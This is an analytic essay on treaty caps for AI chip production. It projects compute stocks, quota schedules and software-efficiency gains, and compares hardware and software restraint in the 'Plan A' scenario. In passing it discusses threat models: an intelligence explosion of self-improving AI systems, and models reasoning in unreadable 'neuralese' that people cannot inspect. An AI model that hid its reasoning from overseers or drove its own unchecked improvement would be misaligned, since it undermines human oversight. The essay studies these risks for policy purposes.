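A cap would make replacements scarce, so owners would probably keep old chips longer. The tight market of 2026 gives some idea of how they would act. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre that opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Long contracts also keep chips running. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing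 this way, so its chips stay in use for several years.

The projections below assume that every chip works for five years.

### The stock at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, excluding most of the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from about 6.9 million a year earlier. Sales in 2025 therefore came to about 13 million, and the stock almost tripled.

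Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents of those chips were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The totals leave out smaller chip designers, which probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's stock.

An estimate for the end of 2026 depends on how fast sales grew. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives yearly growth factors of about 6 for 2023 and 2.5 since 2024.

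At the more recent rate, companies would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to about 53 million. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, sales would be 44 million and the stock would reach 64 million.

Google's chip sales provide a rough check on the lower estimate. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Google 976,000 of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, or 22 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs. If Google's share was still 22 percent, total sales that quarter were about 9 million, consistent with growth of 2.5 times a year. Google's share may have changed, but the lower estimate looks reasonable.

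### More chips and better chips

Better chips have recently added about as much to the growth in computing capacity as higher chip sales have, and a cap on the number of chips wouldn't restrict improvements in performance. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Google together sold about 660,000 chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, while the computing capacity of those sales grew eightfold. On average, the number of chips sold grew by 66 percent a year and the performance of each chip by 71 percent.

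The 71 percent is higher than the 60 percent a year that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers, partly because Google was replacing a small TPU equivalent to 0.2 H100s with one equivalent to 0.9.

A count of chips can be badly misleading about computing capacity. From the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold fell by 15 percent, while their total computing capacity rose by 92 percent. The number of processor dies in those chips rose by 36 percent, because Nvidia was moving from the one-die Hopper to the two-die Blackwell.

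Export controls explain some of this, since Nvidia stopped selling the weak H20 to China during those months. Excluding the H20, the number of chips rose by 15 percent and computing capacity doubled.

### Ten years under four caps

The projections assume that a treaty takes effect in January 2027 and caps annual output at the 2026 level. Each of the four caps uses a different unit, either chips, wafers' worth of processors, memory stacks or H100-equivalents. All four projections start from annual output of 33 million H100-equivalents and a stock of 53 million.

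For chips, the low and high growth rates are the two measured trends, 36 and 60 percent a year. For wafers and HBM stacks, the low rate is the growth in 16-bit performance per wafer or stack from the H100 to Rubin, and the high rate is the growth in 8-bit performance.

| Cap on | Growth per unit | Output, year 5 | Output, year 10 | Stock, year 5 | Stock, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 36–60% | 154–346 | 714–3,630 | 455–835 | 2,120–8,750 |
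| HBM stacks | 26–54% | 105–286 | 333–2,480 | 348–721 | 1,100–6,250 |
| Processor wafers | 20–46% | 82–219 | 204–1,450 | 295–590 | 733–3,910 |
| Performance | 0% | 33 | 33 | 165 | 165 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents. Growth rates are per year.*

In the first row, growth of 36 percent a year multiplies output by 1.36⁵, or 4.7, after five years and by 1.36¹⁰, or about 22, after ten. At 60 percent a year, output is 110 times as high after ten years.

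Even the loosest cap would slow growth at first. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year without a cap, annual output would reach 714 million H100-equivalents in a little over three years. Under the cap on chips, reaching that level would take ten years at the low growth rate. But the stock of installed compute would still grow 40-fold over those ten years.

The ranges are wide because small differences in growth rates compound. For HBM and wafers, the high rates fit H100-equivalents better, since that unit measures 8-bit performance. But those rates are less likely to last for a decade, because Nvidia can't keep devoting more of each chip to 8-bit arithmetic indefinitely, and TSMC's plans suggest that transistor density will grow more slowly.

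Performance per chip can grow faster than 60 percent a year. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit performance per package grew by about 73 percent a year, and designers can keep adding dies to a package even after each die improves more slowly.

### Why the stock rises under a fixed performance cap

The performance cap holds annual output at 33 million H100-equivalents, but the installed stock still triples. Few chips are due to retire in the treaty's first years because the world had so few five years earlier.

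| Year | Made | Retired | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | – | 53 |
| 2027 | 33 | 0.3 | 86 |
| 2028 | 33 | 1.3 | 118 |
| 2029 | 33 | 5.3 | 145 |
| 2030 | 33 | 13 | 165 |
| 2031 | 33 | 33 | 165 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents, under a fixed performance cap.*

The stock stops growing in 2031, when the chips made in 2026 retire and the year's output only replaces them. From then on:

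stock = annual output × chip lifetime

The stock levels off at 99 million H100-equivalents if chips last three years, and at 198 million if they last six. Owners could therefore double the eventual stock by keeping their chips twice as long, with no increase in production.

Chips don't all fail at exactly five years old. If a fifth of the stock failed each year instead, the total would approach the same 165 million more slowly, reaching about 128 million after five years.

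The largest AI developers' computing could grow faster than the stock if they used a greater share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. In its illustration, their share starts at 20 percent, their computing grows a third faster than the world's, and they use about 80 percent within five years. If that happened while the stock tripled under a performance cap, their computing would grow about twelvefold. A treaty meant to slow the most advanced models would need to plan for this growth as well as the world total.

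### How quickly each quota would have to fall

The drafters can choose to hold either annual output or the installed stock steady. To hold annual output steady, they divide each year's quota by the growth in performance per unit:

Q(next year) = Q(this year) ÷ (1 + g)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate. For chips, growth of 36 percent a year means a cut of 26 percent a year.

Holding the stock steady is harder because each year's output has to equal that year's retirements. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only 0.3 million H100-equivalents would retire in 2027, so factories would have to cut output by 99 percent. They would then have to raise it again to 33 million by 2031, when the chips made in 2026 retired, and cut it by 99 percent the next year. This cycle would repeat every five years.

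A constant output of 10.6 million, a fifth of the starting stock, avoids these swings. The stock would still rise by almost 50 percent, to about 78 million in 2029, but it would return to its starting level of 53 million in 2031 and stay there. This requires a cut of about 68 percent in the first year. The first cut would be 48 percent if chips lasted three years and 73 percent if they lasted six. In later years, the quota would have to fall at the same rate as for steady output.

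| Cap on | Yearly cut | Steady output: quota in year 5 | Steady output: quota in year 10 | Steady stock: quota in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 26–38% | 21–10% | 4.6–0.9% | 6.9–3.1% |
| HBM stacks | 21–35% | 31–12% | 9.9–1.3% | 10–3.7% |
| Processor wafers | 17–32% | 40–15% | 16–2.3% | 13–4.9% |
| Performance | none | 100% | 100% | 32% |

*Quotas as a percentage of 2026 output. The first number in each range assumes slow hardware progress and the second assumes fast progress. The last column also includes the first-year cut of 68 percent.*

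These schedules could be hard to defend in public. A treaty that cut chip production by 95 percent over ten years would look almost like a ban, even though at the lower growth rate it would only hold the computing power produced each year at its 2026 level. Governments would also be tempted to skip a scheduled cut, and one skipped year would leave every later quota about 36 percent too high.

Another way to hold the stock steady is to allow new production only in exchange for old chips that owners destroy in front of inspectors. The regulator then doesn't need to know how long chips last. But the exchange has to be measured in computing performance. If owners could swap one package for another, replacing an A100 with a Rubin would increase computing performance 28-fold.

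These schedules allow only for better hardware. More efficient AI software would require further cuts under all four caps.

### Chips made before the start date

Manufacturers and buyers would see a treaty coming and try to make and store chips before it took effect. Nvidia already keeps a large inventory, even without a cap to anticipate. According to Epoch AI, in January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of partly finished products, valued at production cost. Roughly three-quarters of that was for GPUs. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so the finished GPUs would be equivalent to about a million B200s, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which was more than a tenth of the stock at the time.

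The parties could require companies to declare their inventories on the day of signing, and could count undelivered chips against the first year's quotas. The declaration should include loose dies and HBM stacks. A cap on finished packages would count these parts when they became chips, but a wafer cap would miss dies that a factory had already made.

The choice of reference year could matter more than hoarding. If negotiations lasted through 2027 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a treaty that froze output at the latest annual level would allow 83 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 33 million. A performance cap would then let the stock level off at more than 400 million rather than 165 million. Drafters can prevent this by naming 2026 as the reference year when talks begin.

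Epoch AI assumes that chips are sold about ten weeks after their wafers are finished, with a range of eight to 14 weeks. If processing a wafer takes four months, its chips reach buyers about six months after work on the wafer begins.

A cap that counted wafers at the start of processing would therefore not affect chip sales for about half a year. At the average rate for 2026, manufacturers would sell another 17 million H100-equivalents from wafers already in production, adding almost a third to the stock. A cap that counted packages at their final test would apply to these chips, although manufacturers would object that they had started the wafers legally.

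Installing chips adds a further delay. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Inspectors who measured only the chips running in data centres could therefore see the stock rise for most of a year after a wafer cap began, even if every factory obeyed it.

### When the forecast is wrong

A tightening schedule is a forecast written into law. If the treaty assumes that performance per unit will grow at rate *g₀* and it grows at rate *g*, annual computing after *n* years will be

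((1 + g) ÷ (1 + g₀))ⁿ

times the intended level. Suppose the drafters assume that performance per chip will grow by 36 percent a year and it grows by 60 percent. After ten years, factories will be producing five times as much computing as the treaty intended. If the drafters make the opposite mistake, output will fall to a fifth of the intended level.

Good forecasters can come close for a year or two, but a tightening schedule might have to last five times as long. The 2025 *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo's group, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That path implies about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 was about 10 percent higher, and the estimate of 53 million for 2026 is almost 30 percent higher.

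Hardware also improves in jumps, so a projection based on the correct long-run rate can still be badly wrong for any one year. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that the average Nvidia AI chip sold was equivalent to 0.86 H100s in the third quarter of 2023, 0.78 a year later and 2.3 the year after that. The average fell in the first year because Nvidia began selling the H20, then almost tripled as Blackwell replaced Hopper.

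If a treaty had cut the number of Nvidia's chips by 26 percent a year from 2023, the chips' total computing performance would have been a third below the starting level after one year and 45 percent above it after two. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in performance per dollar, which grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

A recent slowdown could mislead drafters in the same way. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in computing sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Drafters who based a schedule on sales in those months would probably have set too low a rate, just before Rubin reached the market with 3.5 times the B300's 8-bit speed.

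The parties can limit such errors by correcting the quota every year from measured performance:

Q(next year) = target computing ÷ (last measured performance per unit × expected growth since then)

If the regulator expects 36 percent growth and the actual rate is 60 percent, next year's output will be about 18 percent too high. The following year's calculation will start from the new measurement, so the error won't compound as it would under a fixed schedule. But the regulator would have to score every chip on sale to calculate the average, even under a cap on chips or wafers.

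## Allowing for more efficient AI software

A performance cap can hold the world's output of computing steady, but it can't stop developers from getting more out of each chip. They keep improving their training methods and data, so each year they can match an older model with less computing. A drafter who wants to limit what AI can do has to allow for these improvements as well as better hardware.

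### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and software in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software efficiency by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, better software lets it train an equally good model with a third as much, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it uses 10²⁵ FLOP again, it gets a better model, with an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

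If the company also uses five times as much physical compute, its effective compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times the original figure. Such growth is realistic, as Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

Effective compute only makes sense relative to a base year. In Open Philanthropy's example, one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software.

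The measure works less well for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Under the formula, that counts as a gain of more than thirtyfold. But someone had to train the large model first, and distillation wouldn't have produced a model better than the original.

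### How fast software improves

A common estimate is that software efficiency triples every year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold increase. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues published it in 2024, using data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches models to reason.

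Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its main method gives a sixfold efficiency gain a year, and two alternative methods give tenfold and twentyfold gains.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each capability level, it tracks the models that set new lows for the training compute used to reach it. A subjectively weighted average of these trends gives a sixtyfold efficiency gain a year, which means that the compute needed halves about every two months.

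Other estimates measure cost. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure includes cheaper hardware and lower prices as well as better software. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, so hardware probably accounts for a factor of about 1.5 and everything else for a factor of about nine.

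*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that software improvements make AI models about three times more efficient to run each year. To try to isolate the effect of software, it looks only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute for the same performance, 2012–2023 | 3 |
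| Training compute for the same score across many benchmarks | 6 |
| Training compute to catch up with an existing capability | 60 |
| Cost of running open models at the same score, without hardware gains | 3 |
| Cost of the same benchmark score, including hardware and prices | 13 |

Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between two and fifty. He calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks don't stay useful for long, so the trends are often based on a handful of models. One trend implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. The 2024 estimate also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any time, and correcting for that could greatly reduce the growth rate.

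One simple check is to compare two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad exam called MMLU. According to Epoch AI, the difference implies that software efficiency grew by a factor of two to five a year.

### Gains that appear only at scale

If Ho's 2024 estimate is right, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most improvements cut compute by less than half. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain for small models was under a hundredfold.

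The researchers then compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, most language models used a type of network called an LSTM, which the Transformer has since replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If that trend continues at larger scales, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 350 at the amounts of compute typical of notable models in 2023.

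A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data gave another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total in logarithmic terms.

Much of what looks like steady software progress may therefore come from using the same inventions with more compute. Suppose developers stopped inventing anything and just trained larger Transformers each year, scaling them up at the pace of the past decade. The Transformers' efficiency would still seem to rise by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it wouldn't rise relative to earlier Transformers. If a cap stopped the largest training runs from growing, this part of software progress would stop too.

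The evidence for this comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their experiments also leave out reasoning training and better data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large part of recent progress, because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A cap on chips would do less to slow improvements that need little extra training compute.

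### What a production cap can offset

If software efficiency improves threefold a year, physical compute has to fall by two-thirds every year to keep effective compute constant. After five years, 0.4 percent of the original physical compute would be left. At 2.1-fold a year the yearly cut would be 52 percent, and at Ho's best guess of tenfold it would be 90 percent.

No limit on production can achieve this, because the chips already in use keep working. The table assumes that all production stops at the end of 2026, when the installed stock is 53 million H100-equivalents. As in the earlier projections, each chip works for exactly five years.

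| End of year | Stock needed to hold effective compute level | Stock if production stops | Effective compute if production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 18 | 53 | 160 |
| 2028 | 5.9 | 51 | 460 |
| 2029 | 2.0 | 46 | 1,200 |
| 2030 | 0.7 | 33 | 2,700 |
| 2031 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents. The last column is in 2026 software terms and assumes threefold progress a year.*

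Even with no new chips, effective compute grows about fiftyfold in four years. The collapse in 2031 is unrealistic, since owners would keep their old chips longer. If a fifth of the stock failed each year instead, effective compute would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that failure rate, it would shrink only if software progress slowed to less than 25 percent a year.

A cap can still remove the growth that comes from hardware, which is a large part of the total. Suppose some dangerous capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, a developer reaches it in about 2.6 years. If training compute stops growing, it takes 6.3 years. With tenfold software progress, the times are 1.8 and 3.0 years, so the cap delays the capability by only about 15 months. The real delay would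 be shorter in both cases, because the installed stock of chips keeps growing for several years under a fixed performance cap.

To offset gains in software efficiency as well, governments would have to reduce the existing stock of chips, for example by buying chips back and destroying them. They could also lower the limit on individual training runs, but it would have to fall quickly. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement in about two years if software efficiency improved threefold a year. At the sixtyfold catch-up rate, it would fit in seven months.

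Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as efficiency improves, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, since few people can advance the most capable models. These measures would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

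### How scarce chips would affect research

These calculations assume that software keeps improving at the same rate whatever happens to hardware. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might slow software progress too.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures AI capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

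Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is software efficiency *A* times training compute *C*. In the second, the speed of software progress depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help.

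If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, software progress settles at a rate proportional to it:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, and the researchers assume that companies split their compute between training and experiments in a constant ratio. It follows that the time horizon grows in proportion to total research compute. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth also halves.

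They apply this to OpenAI's own forecasts, in which spending slows down around 2028. On those forecasts, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its AI systems have grown at nearly the same rate. Under a fixed performance cap, the leading developers might still get about twelve times as much compute within five years by using a larger share of a growing stock. In the model, the time horizon would then also grow roughly twelvefold, compared with about 380-fold if the past trend continued.

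If research compute stopped growing, software would still improve, but more and more slowly. With β set to 1 for illustration, software that had been improving threefold a year would be 6.5 times as efficient after five years, instead of the 243 times it would reach if the threefold pace continued. A thousandfold gain would take about 900 years.

That last number shows how much depends on the assumption that only compute matters, which Whitfill and colleagues say is contestable. The assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

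With their estimates for OpenAI, that version also gives a less extreme result for a complete freeze. If the company's staff kept growing 60 percent a year while its compute stayed the same, software efficiency would eventually improve by about 35 percent a year, and the time horizon would double about every five years.

AI systems that do research would count as additional staff, and their number and ability could grow much faster than 60 percent a year. There are already signs of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

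The researchers tested part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate, as the theory predicts. But this tested only the first equation. The second equation, which links software progress to experiments, matters most for a cap, and there has been no long slowdown in compute to test it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

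### How much compute past inventions needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that researchers can do a lot with very few chips. It lists 36 inventions that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing the original researchers used for each. It then examines how many of the inventions would have been possible under a limit on computing.

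About half of the inventions would have been possible if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible if total operations had been limited to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A quarter of the inventions needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

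The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could repeat them in 28 hours.

A worldwide production cap would be much looser than these limits. The projected stock of chips at the end of 2026 could supply 53,000 research groups with 1,000 H100-equivalents each. But research needs are growing. Among inventions that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median invention in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

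The study probably underestimates the resources that research takes. It counts experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, later tests on larger models, and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept secret. An idea can work well in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse, so someone has to test it at scale before a company will risk an expensive training run on it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over how fast AI could improve itself.

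Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The Transformer took little computing power to invent, but most of its benefit came when developers trained much larger models. A production cap probably wouldn't prevent a similar invention, but it would limit how much developers could gain from it.

### Whether scarcity makes researchers more efficient

Some people expect the opposite effect, that researchers short of chips will find ways to need fewer. Barnett acknowledges this possibility, which he sums up as "scarcity breeds creativity." Researchers would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different inventions that take little compute to develop and that help models with little compute.

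DeepSeek is an example, as it had to work around the slow links between its export-limited H800 chips. Five of the 17 inventions that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could also build on research by companies with far more chips. Under a worldwide cap, no company would have plentiful new chips, so there would be less such research to build on.

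Scarcity would plausibly change what researchers work on, but there is little evidence that it would speed up progress overall. AI companies already have strong reasons to save compute, because they spend billions of dollars on it. A change in research direction could still be a problem for a treaty, because inventions that help models with little compute are the most useful to a secret project with a few thousand chips.

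### Restraining software or hardware

The Plan A scenario holds back software and lets hardware grow. Plan A projects that without a deal, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2030. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it until 2040. Companies can keep researching new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

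The safety argument for this arrangement is that plentiful hardware lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as very large models that reason in readable text. When hardware is scarce, developers have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read.

Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees that scaling by hardware is probably safer while the deal lasts, but worries about what happens if it breaks down. By the scenario's estimate, every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast.

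The scenario's hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would therefore make an intelligence explosion 25 times as fast as in 2030, and the further hundredfold growth by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson compares the accumulated hardware to dry tinder. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the banned algorithms at once.

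How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have ended in disaster anyway, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before.

The objection about serial bottlenecks is that some research steps take the same time however many chips are available. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, having a thousand times as many chips allows more experiments that week but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell makes the related point that even millions of AIs doing research may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results.

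A small amount of unavoidable waiting changes Davidson's figures a lot. Suppose 5 percent of the year-long intelligence explosion, or about 18 days, is spent on steps that more compute can't speed up. The whole process then takes 32 days if the rest goes 25 times as fast, and 19 days if the rest goes 600 times as fast, so the hundredfold growth in compute after 2033 saves less than two weeks. Nineteen days is still alarmingly short, but it would give a rival government some time to react.

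Plan A relies on that reaction. Its answer to the dry-tinder worry, as Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other could cut off its chips and destroy its data centres.

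Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both countries would lose their data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry that exists by then in the scenario. China would also end up further behind. In the scenario, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as many of the older chips that both countries keep in storage. China might therefore prefer to race with the chips it had.

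Davidson leans towards reversing Plan A by stopping the building of chips and chip factories first and letting AI improve slowly through software. He prefers this mainly because it is easier to undo. Governments that start with a hardware cap can allow more chips later if they find that software alone is too dangerous. If they let hardware grow and then changed their minds, they would have to destroy enormously expensive data centres and factories. This argument about reversibility is persuasive, though Davidson says he isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

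A hardware cap alone wouldn't slow software progress. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 27-fold in three years. Davidson's plan would therefore need controls on software too, which is harder to contain because people can copy or steal it. He suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale. Developers could also design their software to run badly on any hardware except their own, so a secret project would gain less by stealing it.

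One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on data centres can't prevent disaster while researchers are free to publish, because someone may discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. That reader wanted to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances. A reply objected that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another reader pointed out that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms would have a much larger effect in Plan A's world, where compute is plentiful, than under a cap on hardware.

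### Capping research compute

Governments could instead limit how much compute AI companies use for research. One proposal combines a fixed ceiling on each company's total research compute with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. Companies could still buy unlimited chips for serving customers, and governments could adjust the limits as they learned more about the risks.

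This would act directly on the experimental compute that drives software progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model. A production cap acts on it only indirectly, because a company that can't buy more chips can still move the ones it has from serving customers to research. If half its chips serve customers and half do research, it can double its research compute by turning customers away. Ordinary users of AI might therefore be the first people affected by a production cap.

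Barnett mentions 10²¹ FLOP a month as an example of a research cap, which is about what one H100 can do in that time at 40 percent of its peak. A limit that low would stop nearly all work on large models, including research on making them safe, but raising it enough for useful safety research would also allow many of the inventions in his list that need little computing.

A research cap is also harder to verify than a production cap. Inspectors would have to work inside data centres and tell research apart from serving customers, and the two can look alike. When developers train a model to reason, for example, the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does for customers. A company could also train its next model on the answers its current model gives paying customers.
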